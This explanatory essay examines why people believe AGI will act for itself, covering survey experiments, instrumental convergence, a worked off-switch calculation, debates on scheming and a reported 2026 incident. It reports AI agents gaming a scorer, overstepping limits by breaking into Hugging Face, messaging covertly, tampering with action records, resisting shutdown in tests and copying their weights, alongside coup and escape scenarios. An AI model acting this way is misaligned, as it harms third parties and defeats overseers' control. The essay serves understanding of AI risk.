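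The research began with a survey of 300 Americans. Those who thought AI was more autonomous were more likely to believe the theories, with a correlation of 0.32. Belief was not significantly related to how intelligent they thought AI was, even though much of the talk about AGI is about how clever it would be. The survey cannot show which came first, and someone who already believes that AI is plotting against humanity will naturally think it can act independently.

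Zhao and colleagues therefore ran three experiments. They told participants about ShopWise, a fictional system that recommends products in a shopping app, or ChatBanker, a fictional chatbot in a banking app. Some participants read that the system needed instructions or information from its users, and others read that it did not. The researchers also varied whether the system served the interests of its users or those of the developers or the bank.

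Autonomy raised conspiracy beliefs in all three experiments. For ShopWise, the average rose from 2.83 to 3.74 on a seven-point scale, a *d* of about 0.6. For ChatBanker, it rose from 2.59 to 3.13, a *d* of about 0.35. When the researchers repeated the ShopWise experiment with 400 Americans and 397 people in China, the combined average rose from 2.73 to 3.43. The averages stayed below 4, the scale's midpoint, so even participants who read about the autonomous version tended to reject the theories.

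These effects are larger than the effect of Corion's autonomy on perceived harm, possibly because of concerns about privacy. A shopping app that needs no instructions must learn what you want in some other way, presumably by watching you. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their description of autonomy involved possible invasions of privacy. Since several of the theories were about surveillance, participants may have been responding to the data collection rather than to the app's independence.

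Whose interests the system served mattered about as much. Belief in the theories fell from 3.61 to 2.97 when ShopWise served its users rather than its developers, and by half a point when ChatBanker did. People who distrust AI companies may therefore be wary of an independent system partly because they doubt it will work for them.

In the first ShopWise experiment, participants who read about the more autonomous version also thought its interests were slightly less aligned with users' interests, although the researchers had varied the two properties independently. The repeat study found the same effect among Americans but not among Chinese participants. For ChatBanker, any such effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Some Americans, at least, seem to infer from a machine's autonomy that it isn't working for its users. That inference is close to an intuitive version of misalignment,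 but the Chinese result is a reason not to assume it is universal.

Zhao and colleagues expected autonomy to fuel conspiracy beliefs by making AI seem more threatening to society. The results supported this in both ShopWise experiments but not in the ChatBanker one. In the ChatBanker experiment, people's beliefs about the chatbot changed even though their sense of threat barely did, so fear cannot be the only reason autonomy makes people suspicious.

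In an earlier study, *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) tested a more alarming kind of autonomy. They showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks, telling some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety (a "realistic threat") and to what makes humans distinctive (an "identity threat"). Yogeeswaran et al. had found both kinds of threat in reactions to very human-like robots, especially ones that outperformed people.

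Unlike readers of the Corion vignettes, these viewers also became more opposed to further development, in this case research on robots. The realistic threats often explained more of that opposition than the identity threats, so people seemed to object more because robots might take their jobs or hurt them than because robots made humans feel less special.

The robots' ability to disregard commands may explain why the results differ from those for Corion. A vacuum cleaner that plans its own route is acting independently, but one that keeps going after you press "stop" is a problem. Participants read that Corion changed its goal when nobody was giving it orders, but never that it refused to obey. The two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Złotowski and colleagues used video rather than text, showed robots with bodies, and asked about robotics research rather than bans.

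### Human-like wording and human-like behavior

If people infer minds so readily, the way journalists and companies write about AI might encourage them to do so. Critics have long objected to phrases such as "the model thinks" for this reason. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this objection with 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most of them read several pages of excerpts from real articles about either recommendation systems or large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The researchers prepared two versions of each set, with the same facts but different wording. In one, they wrote that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other, that nobody fully understood "the mechanisms behind them".

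Participants answered questions before and after reading, including whether humans might become unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI systems. The researchers compared the changes using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the results fit one hypothesis than another. A factor of 5 in favor of "no effect" means the results are five times as probable if the wording makes no difference as if it does. Bayes factors can therefore provide evidence that an effect is absent or tiny, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find one.

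When Hou and colleagues combined their results for language models and recommendation systems, the evidence favored no effect on views about losing control and on almost everything else they measured. For recommendation systems alone, the evidence also favored no effect on views about losing control. For language models alone, the more human-like of the two, it was too weak to favor either side. The researchers caution that they tested only a single reading session, and that years of exposure to human-like language might have an effect.

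Another 97 participants read openly alarming articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. Afterwards, they had a much worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The evidence on whether they worried more about losing control was inconclusive. The questions about control were different before and after the reading, and there was no comparison group, so any change in the answers is hard to interpret.

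These results are compatible with the Corion experiments because Hou and colleagues changed only the wording, while Pauketat and colleagues changed what the machine could do. People may care a good deal about whether a system abandons the task it was given, but little about whether a journalist writes that it "decides" or "computes". If so, removing human-like verbs from news stories would do little to calm fears of AGI, at least in the short run.

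### Why "it will act for itself" sounds natural

Nearly everything that acts independently in ordinary life, such as a dog, a toddler or a colleague, also has feelings and wants. People are therefore usually right to infer an inner life from independent behavior, and films about rebellious machines may reinforce this habit. The inference is less reliable with AI, because a coding agent can work alone all night without any sign of feelings or aims of its own.

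The phrase "it will act for itself" fits this habit well. "Act" requires only operational autonomy, but "for itself" suggests someone with interests to serve. A person who has heard that AI agents now work unsupervised can easily infer such interests, much as readers of Experiment 1 inferred Corion's feelings. This plausibly explains why people so rarely have to defend the phrase in conversation. The experiments don't establish that explanation, because no one asked participants whether Corion would resist being switched off or turn against its owners, and the participants were people who take surveys online. The experiments show that people make the inference easily, but not how often it contributes to a real person's fear of AGI.

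Correcting the inference would not remove much of the fear either. People are often reassured that AGI will have no feelings, and readers in the crossed Corion experiments largely believed this when told. They still saw slightly more danger in AI when Corion could choose its own goals, whether or not it could feel. In this respect they were closer to AI safety researchers than talk of machines with minds might suggest. The researchers' argument from instrumental convergence is about what a system's goals give it reason to do, so it would also apply to a machine that felt nothing.

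## The argument that AGI will act for itself

People who say that AGI will act for itself rarely set out their reasoning in full. It usually amounts to something like this:

1. An AGI will be intelligent enough to have its own aims.
2. Those aims will include its own survival.
3. Its aims will conflict with ours.
4. Therefore, it will act against us.

AI safety researchers reach a similar conclusion from different premises. Their argument doesn't assume that the machine is conscious, hates anyone or cares about itself, so some of the best-known objections to the popular version don't apply to it. Its weaknesses mainly concern which goals AI systems will have and how strongly those goals favor staying in operation.

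Conflicting aims don't by themselves lead to hostile action, so the popular conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. When two drivers want the same parking space, one of them usually drives on because the space isn't worth a fight. An AGI whose aims conflicted with ours might likewise cooperate for as long as people could stop it. The argument also needs the premise that the AGI expects to succeed, which depends partly on whether people could still switch it off.

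"Its own aims" is also ambiguous. It could mean goals the AGI sets for itself or a misaligned version of a goal its developers assigned. People who make the popular argument mostly seem to mean the first, but the researchers' argument holds for both.

### The version without malice

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in the journal *Science*. One of his examples was a factory programmed to maximize bottle production. It could bankrupt its owner by making far more bottles than anyone will buy, months before he realizes he should have stopped it. The damage comes from the factory following its program, not from rebelling. Wiener warned that if a machine acts too quickly or irrevocably for us to interfere, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want.

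Wiener's factory doesn't resist correction either, so an owner who noticed the bottles in time could turn it off. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason why some machines might resist. He argued that a robot designed only to win at chess would, without special precautions, try to stop people from turning it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot can't win games while it is off, and more computing power would help it win more of them. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless the designers counteract them.

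In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By "intelligence", he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. If he is right, a system could be brilliant at planning and have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on a beach, and we couldn't rely on its intelligence to make it realize that this is pointless. But the thesis is only about which combinations are possible, so it gives no reason to expect anyone to build such a system.

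Bostrom's other idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some means are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Keeping one's goals is the least obvious of these. If people reprogrammed the sand counter to count shells, it would count less sand, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. Joseph Carlsmith later built a longer argument about power-seeking AI on the same idea.

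On this view, a machine would value survival much as a driver values gasoline. Drivers don't love gasoline, but almost every trip requires some.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) combines these ideas into an argument about human extinction. It starts from the difficulty of specifying what we want, illustrated by King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. A system with a badly specified goal would resist correction. Meanwhile, it might repeatedly improve its own intelligence until people could no longer regain control.

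Only the last part of this argument requires superintelligence. A much less capable agent could have just as much reason to protect itself from shutdown, though it would be worse at it. Swoboda and colleagues write that an AI would probably prioritize its own continued operation "regardless of its ultimate purpose". This is a stronger claim than Bostrom's, which covers a wide range of goals but not all of them.

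### A worked example

Suppose an agent has the single goal of finishing a task. If it keeps running, it finishes with probability 0.95, and if its operators switch it off, it has no chance of finishing. There is a 20% chance that they will switch it off. The agent can leave the switch alone or disable it, which takes effort that costs 0.01 on the same scale. The expected scores are:

- Leave the switch alone: (0.80 × 0.95) + (0.20 × 0) = 0.76
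- Disable the switch: 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94

An agent built to maximize a score will disable its off switch if being shut down would lower that score, even though nothing in its calculation represents a fear of death or a dislike of its operators. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if someone switches it off.

The agent's gain from disabling the switch is the chance of a shutdown multiplied by the agent's chance of success, or 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19. Disabling the switch is worthwhile whenever this gain exceeds the loss from doing so. If that loss is 0.01, the agent would still disable the switch when the chance of a shutdown is only 2%, for a gain of 0.019, but not when it is 1%, for a gain of 0.0095.

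The result assumes that the agent's model of the world includes the switch, that the agent can disable it, that the agent's score depends only on finishing the task, and that it picks the option with the highest expected score. A chess program is built to win, but it doesn't meet the first two assumptions. It models only the game and can only choose between chess moves, so the chance that someone will unplug the computer doesn't affect its play.

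We also assumed that disabling the switch always works. Suppose instead that the operators might catch the agent trying and shut it down at once. If they would catch it more than about 19% of the time, the agent does better by leaving the switch alone. But it does so only because of the risk of getting caught, and a more capable agent might be harder to catch.

Changing the goal can remove the incentive itself. The table shows how the two options compare under five different goals.

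| What counts toward the agent's score | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Finishing the task, with a penalty of 0.20 for disabling the switch | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Finishing the task, with a payment of 0.95 if the operators switch it off | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| The task getting done, when an equally good replacement would take over after a shutdown | 0.95 | 0.94 |
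| Finishing the task if the operators want it done, with −1 for finishing it against their wishes | 0.76 | 0.56 |

Only the agent with the first goal gains by disabling the switch, but each of the other goals has its own problem. The penalty covers only the act the developers thought of. If the agent could copy itself to another computer and lose 0.05 from its score, it would score 0.90 without touching the switch.

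The reward for being switched off has to be set exactly. If the developers set it at 1 instead of 0.95, the agent would score higher when off than when running, and would have a reason to get itself switched off. Even with the right reward, it would have no particular reason to keep the switch working. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues examined such problems in "Corrigibility" (2015), a paper about designing agents that accept correction.

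An agent with the last goal treats a decision to switch it off as evidence that finishing the task would be wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied agents like this in "The Off-Switch Game" (2017). The agent's good behavior depends on its trust in the operators. In our example, if it believed that more than about 53% of shutdowns were mistakes, it would again do better by disabling the switch.

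Whether an AGI will seek to survive depends on its goals. In a toy example, researchers can easily write a goal that gives the system no incentive to survive, but developers don't write the goals of modern AI systems as formulas. They train these systems by rewarding some behavior and discouraging the rest, and can't easily check what a system has learned to pursue. In laboratory tests, some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown, though researchers disagree about why.

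### Intelligence and the will to dominate

A well-known objection is that people who fear AGI confuse intelligence with a desire for power. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and that the goals come from elsewhere. He says humans want to dominate because they evolved by competing with one another, and an artificial mind need not share that desire. In "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun similarly argue that the survival instinct is a product of evolution, which machines have not gone through.

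This is a good objection to the popular argument. In the experiments with Corion, the fictional assistant, people readily inferred one mental property from another, and people who accept the popular argument similarly infer ambition from intelligence. But Pinker's point that goals come from outside intelligence is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. It implies that intelligence doesn't bring kindness any more than it brings a desire for power. And the agent in the worked example disables its switch without any desire to dominate.

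LeCun and Russell debated this argument on Facebook in 2019. Russell described a simple model in which a coffee-fetching robot would disable a human who might switch it off. LeCun replied that people would have to be extraordinarily stupid to give a superintelligent machine such an open-ended goal without safeguards. By then, they mostly disagreed about engineering. LeCun expected designers to write goals that ruled out bad behavior, while Russell worried that they would leave gaps, such as one that lets an agent copy itself elsewhere.

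Pinker also objects that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would surely understand that we didn't mean our instructions so literally. It probably would, but it could understand what people want without wanting the same thing, just as a con artist understands his victims' wishes.

Part of the optimists' case depends on machines having no evolved drives. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI risk from hundreds of interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found six optimistic arguments about existential risk that relied on AI being designed rather than evolved, and ten that relied on there being no credible path to superintelligence any time soon. Fourteen pessimistic arguments relied on a misaligned superintelligence pursuing goals that had no place for humans. The guests on one podcast don't represent all experts,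 but many optimists evidently doubt that superintelligence is coming soon, whatever goals it might have.

Koçak and colleagues also compared the two sides' arguments in pairs to find where they first disagreed. About 40% of the basic disagreements about existential risk concerned cause and effect, 26% concerned predictions, and only 11% concerned values. Both sides want humanity to survive, so evidence about how AI systems behave could in principle change minds.

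### AI as a tool

Other critics deny that AI needs to have aims at all. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, pointed out that Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to you, but doesn't try to make you take it. He suggested that people could also build very powerful AI as a tool that offers answers and leaves the decisions to its users. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler similarly argued that many specialized AI services with limited tasks could together do everything we would want from an AGI, without any single agent pursuing long-term goals.

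This objection succeeds against the view that intelligence must come with aims, but it looks much weaker than it did in 2012 as a prediction about what companies will build. Customers would rather have a bug fixed than read advice about it, so companies have a strong reason to sell agents, and they already do.

The way developers train agents also encourages them to pursue goals. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts many difficult tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, which makes it more likely to repeat what it did. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the whole point of this training is to create software that pursues goals creatively. She accepts that the motives of these systems are in many ways alien to ours, but thinks it would be silly to avoid the words "motives" and "goals" altogether.

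The word "want" may be only a figure of speech when applied to a machine, but you can predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win, and you will lose to it whether or not it wants anything. How widely a system behaves this way matters more. A chess program pursues its goal only on the board, while an agent with access to a computer might pursue a goal by any method the computer allows.

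### How many goals favor keeping options open

The worked example shows that one goal favors disabling the switch, but the instrumental convergence thesis covers a wide range of goals. In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the thesis. They define the power of a position, roughly, as the best score an agent could achieve from there, averaged over many possible goals. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to move toward positions that leave more options open.

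Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or keep running and later choose among three other outcomes. A goal gives each of the four outcomes a different value. There are 24 ways to assign four values to four outcomes, and in 18 of them the highest value belongs to an outcome the agent can reach only by running. Avoiding shutdown is therefore best for three-quarters of these goals. If a running agent could choose among 99 outcomes, the share would be 99%.

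We can calculate power in the same example by giving each outcome a random value between 0 and 1. The single outcome after a shutdown is worth 0.5 on average. The best of the other three is worth 0.75 on average, so the agent has more power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, if it keeps running. Again, the agent needs no desire for power, because most goals have their best outcome among the other three.

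The theorem applies only to an agent that makes the best possible choices in an environment it fully understands, and real AI systems are far from that. In a 2022 paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many agents that don't choose perfectly. But "most goals" still means most of the ways of rearranging values among outcomes, and developers don't choose goals by shuffling those values. Turner later warned against treating the theorem as evidence about how trained systems will behave.

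"Power" also means less here than in ordinary speech. A student who picks a broad degree because she hasn't chosen a career is keeping her options open, but no one would say she is seizing power. To conclude that agents would take resources from people, we must also assume that those resources would greatly widen the agents' options and that taking them would be easier than trading for them.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's thesis more directly in "Instrumental Divergence" (2024). He used decision theory to work out how a rational agent would choose if its desires were random. Suppose the agent has to press one of two buttons, and only one lets it survive. If nothing further depends on the choice, random desires are as likely to favor destruction as survival.

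Gallow did find that rational agents with random desires tend to favor choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, or give them more choices later. He found no general bias toward the other means on Bostrom's list, and concluded that these three biases at best weakly support the idea that superintelligence will probably lead to catastrophe.

His result is a strong reason not to say that almost any AGI would fight for its survival. The reply is that developers won't choose goals at random. They build agents to finish tasks, and an agent usually has to be running to finish one. The goals companies want may therefore give an agent more reason to survive than random goals would. But companies can also try to train agents to accept shutdown, and random goals would not include that either.

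### What training produces

A related dispute is whether training would give an AI dangerous goals. Some researchers worry about scheming, in which a system pretends to share its developers' goals so that they will leave it unchanged until it can pursue its own. One argument for expecting scheming is based on the number of possible goals. Many different long-term goals would give a system a reason to behave well during training, but very few match what the developers want, so it may seem likely that training will produce one of the unwanted goals.

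Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this reasoning in "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" (2024). They point out that a similar argument would prove that neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, can't learn anything useful. For any set of training examples, far more possible networks memorize the examples and fail on new ones than learn the general pattern. Yet trained networks often do well on new examples. Training strongly favors some solutions over others, so we can learn little about the chance of getting a bad solution by counting how many there are.

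Some defenders of the counting argument replied that we should count the possible settings of a network's internal numbers, because many more settings can produce simple behavior than complicated behavior. That may save the argument in principle, but it requires scheming to be simple in this sense, which no one has convincingly shown. Belrose and Pope are right that counting goals is a poor way to predict which one a system will have.

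However, their objection doesn't show that training is safe, because training can teach unwanted behavior directly. OpenAI found examples in a 2026 review of one internal model's training. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, exploited a security flaw to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website's controls didn't allow. It took over the computer's administrative powers, changed the time, and was also rewarded. Over part of one training run, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch.

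The agents learned to work around restrictions because doing so earned rewards, and explaining this doesn't require counting possible goals. The problem is more ordinary than scheming, and OpenAI's own records are better evidence for it than a philosophical argument could be.

### The Hugging Face incident

The same internal model was later responsible for most of an incident that looks, at first sight, much like AI acting for itself. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing it and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of text, called a "flag". OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

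Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck began looking for other ways to pass, and one found it could leave messages for the other agents in the names of folders on a shared server.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though no human had told them to. The agents ran their own code on the company's systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

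Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how their flags would be scored, so that they could fool the scorer. OpenAI's report instead describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. But within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had already found a way to calculate the flag for any task. They believed that a scoring program would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI was not using a scorer that read these records, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

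The evidence about motive comes from the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 expressed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. These figures are rough because the sorting was done by AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators had no time to check it carefully. Written reasoning also may not reveal everything that influenced an agent's behavior.

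Under both explanations, the agents were trying to pass the test, either by getting the answers or by finding a way to fool the scorer. Neither report describes the attack as an attempt to gain freedom or take revenge.

The incident provides some support for instrumental convergence. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 expressed a broader interest in shared computer systems or login details, and 44 were exploring to see what they might find. Cotra, one of the investigators, told Patel that the agents did many things for "instrumental convergence-type reasons", without a specific idea of how those things would help them cheat. For example, they worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful later. This is roughly what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted about resources.

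But training may have taught some of this behavior directly, since OpenAI had already rewarded agents for breaking into systems. A habit of collecting access could look the same from the outside as a plan that requires access. Cotra thinks both were involved. Training had reinforced some of the tricks, but she argues it could not have reinforced the whole plan, because the agents had never carried out anything like it.

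The claim that an AI will try to survive has much less support. The investigators list helping other agents and following assignments among the motives for joining the attack, but not staying in operation. Some agents ended their own runs, or risked doing so, to give the others information. One accepted what the agents called "permadeath". Several believed they had already ruined their chances by looking at a calculated flag, and one reasoned that sacrificing itself was rational because its prospects were close to zero.

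The worked example helps explain why these agents gave up survival. An agent with almost no chance of finishing its task gains almost nothing by staying on, and if it also cares about other agents' success, it may gain by stopping. An agent that valued its existence for its own sake would not reason this way. These agents treated survival as a means and gave it up when it was no longer useful, which fits the researchers' version of the argument much better than the popular one.

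The incident also bears on Pinker's point about understanding, because the agents understood enough to recognize that they were breaking the rules. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One declined to join, and another persuaded a fellow agent not to email a stranger under false pretenses. But such doubts rarely stopped the agents, and Wijk and colleagues found no case of one trying to alert a human.

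Whether the agents were acting for themselves depends partly on whose goal they were pursuing. OpenAI had told them to obtain the flag by using a particular flaw, but they pursued a passing score by any method. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. No one gave them the goal of passing by any method, but they seem to have acquired it from training that rewarded high scores.

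Patel asked Cotra why the agents cared about their score on a test, since a test, unlike training, doesn't reward or change the model. She answered that a model that tried only during training would be useless to customers, so developers would reject it. Companies want systems that keep trying hard in new situations, but such systems can also keep pursuing an unwanted goal in those situations.

*The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves and a "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Hammond puts this incident in the first group. The essay also raises the open question of whether the agents would have resisted if OpenAI had tried to turn them off before they could pass. The agents did tamper with records of their actions, but mostly to fool the automatic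 scorer, and the investigators found little sign that they were trying to deceive people.

The circumstances were also unusual. The agents faced impossible tasks, some could keep working for days, and they lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's commercial products. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking tests with the instructions and software that customers use, the models became less likely to break into other systems, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The result is reassuring about ordinary use, though it comes from the company's own preliminary experiments. It also suggests that the models' good behavior depended on conditions that OpenAI had removed.

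The agents acted for themselves in the sense that they chose a large criminal project without any human asking for it. But there is no good evidence that they acted for themselves in the sense most people fear, with interests of their own beyond passing the test and helping one another pass. The distinction made little practical difference to Hugging Face, because its systems were as exposed to agents trying to get a good score as they would have been to agents trying to free themselves.

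## Loss of control and its different meanings

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they did things nobody at OpenAI had approved. Yet OpenAI kept possession of the models and later ran more tests on them. Whether OpenAI "lost control" depends on what the phrase means, and people who fear AGI use it for at least four situations. An AI system might become impossible to stop. People might hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer steer their own societies. Governments might be too slow to regulate the technology. Or a few companies or rulers might keep control of AI and use it to control everyone else.

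Someone can believe in one of these dangers and dismiss the rest, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### A system that nobody can stop

Suppose a company uses an AGI to manage its servers. The engineers notice that it has been deleting records of its actions, so they decide to shut it down. By then it has rented computers in three other countries and copied itself onto them. The engineers switch off the original, but the copies keep running, earn money to pay for their computers, and multiply faster than anyone can find them.

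Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for this kind of disaster. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. The AGI in the example needed the skill to copy itself, a goal that favored doing so, and the means to rent computers. If every payment had required a manager's signature, the escape might have failed at the first step.

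In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers presented files to a model as its own code and weights, the numbers a network learns in training, and the model copied them to new servers. But models couldn't reliably complete other steps toward independence, such as passing a cloud company's identity checks. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems couldn't yet work alone for long enough to escape human control. Their assessment of how long systems can work alone is already dated, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident could keep going for days.

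### A slow handover of decisions

People can also lose control without any AI system resisting them. For example, a bank might use an AI to recommend which loans to approve. If the staff almost always accept its recommendations, the bank might let it approve small loans, then large ones, and eventually lay off the loan officers. The managers could still overrule the AI, but nobody at the bank would know enough to judge when they should.

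*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that something similar could happen to whole societies. People influence governments and markets deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or boycotting a company. But Kulveit and colleagues think the less visible influence people have because economies and states need them to function matters more. About 60% of American GDP pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas expect to earn money from you, and you have money mainly because someone needs your work.

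If AI did people's work more cheaply, less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Similarly, a state that taxed AI profits instead of wages might be able to ignore its citizens, because it would no longer depend on their labor.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people to hand decisions to AI. A company that checks every AI decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Workers and employers will stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which will make it harder for people to take the decisions back. Voters could try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from AI would have more money to spend on changing voters' minds.

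In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or public payments while AI directs more and more of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

Competition removes human oversight only where the oversight costs more than the mistakes it prevents, and even then the law may require it. Airliners can fly most of a route automatically, but they still carry two pilots. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that companies can use their wealth to get such rules repealed. That may be true, but it is a prediction about politics, not a consequence of better AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, identifies another assumption they share, that technological progress will continue uninterrupted.

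Part of the disagreement is about values. Kulveit and colleagues regard permanent disempowerment as an enormous loss even if people live comfortably, because humanity could no longer direct its resources toward its own ends. Someone who cares about living well but little about who runs the economy might not mind.

### Institutions that cannot keep up

By October 2026, AI agents had broken into the websites of private companies, research institutions and several government agencies. Members of Congress from both parties had proposed new laws, but Congress was in recess before the midterm elections. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that none of the proposals was likely to advance soon. The man in his sixties whom Pew quoted worried about this sort of delay.

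Governments have reasons to act slowly. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may pass useless or harmful rules, while one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. AI companies also hold much of the evidence. Existing laws can also favor replacing workers with AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an employer must pay human workers a minimum wage, keep them safe and pay taxes on their labor, but has few such duties if it uses AI instead.

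In a survey of 1,330 American citizens by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. According to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, Republicans were divided on whether government policy would ensure appropriate use, while Democrats and independents mostly thought it wouldn't.

The harm from slow regulation depends on what AI, or the people using it, would do in the meantime. A regulator that takes ten years to approve rules for a harmless product wastes time but doesn't cause a catastrophe.

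### Control in a few hands

AI can also threaten people while doing exactly what its operators want. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive at an AI company and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's newest system. With nobody supervising them, they begin to use it to increase their own power.

Seizing a country normally takes many helpers, who may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. They note that even dictators rely on other people, such as soldiers and civil servants. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed only the leader, the leader would no longer need people who might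 refuse.

Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties, in which someone trains a system to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. Officials might also keep the best AI for planning, persuasion and hacking to themselves until they were strong enough to stage a coup.

Power could also become concentrated through legal means. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a company with a temporary lead could make it permanent by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping the regulations that apply to it.

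*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power alone doesn't show that a catastrophe would follow. Anyone who predicts one must also explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail. Davidson and colleagues provide part of that explanation for coups, because soldiers' refusal to obey orders is one of those ways. The explanation is weaker for patents, which courts and legislatures could still overturn.

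In a May 2026 poll, 78% of Americans said AI companies were encouraging people to use AI to increase the companies' own power (CBS News, 2026). Respondents could agree with several motives, and 71% said the companies wanted scientific and medical advances, so most people don't seem to think power is the only aim.

### Remedies that fit one danger and not another

The table lists a remedy for each situation and a reason it would fail in another.

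| Remedy | Where it fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| An off switch that the system can't disable | A system that nobody can stop | A slow handover, because no single system is to blame |
| Sharing AI profits among citizens | A slow handover that leaves people poor | A system that copies itself, which doesn't depend on how people divide the profits |
| Letting a regulator halt an AI release at once | Slow institutions | A ruler who controls the regulator and uses it against rivals |
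| Buying the army's AI from several independent suppliers | Control in a few hands | Slow institutions, which would have more systems to inspect |

Stopping a rogue system conflicts most sharply with preventing a coup. An AI that always obeyed its operator would not go rogue, but a dictator would want exactly that kind of AI. Spreading powerful AI more widely would weaken the dictator, but it would also create more systems that might escape control.

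Some measures help with both dangers. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, and such an audit might also find a goal that nobody intended. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* commented that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check, which might make it much easier for a misaligned system to take over from them.

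### How the International AI Safety Report defines it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) defines loss of control more narrowly than most of this discussion does. It applies the term only when AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

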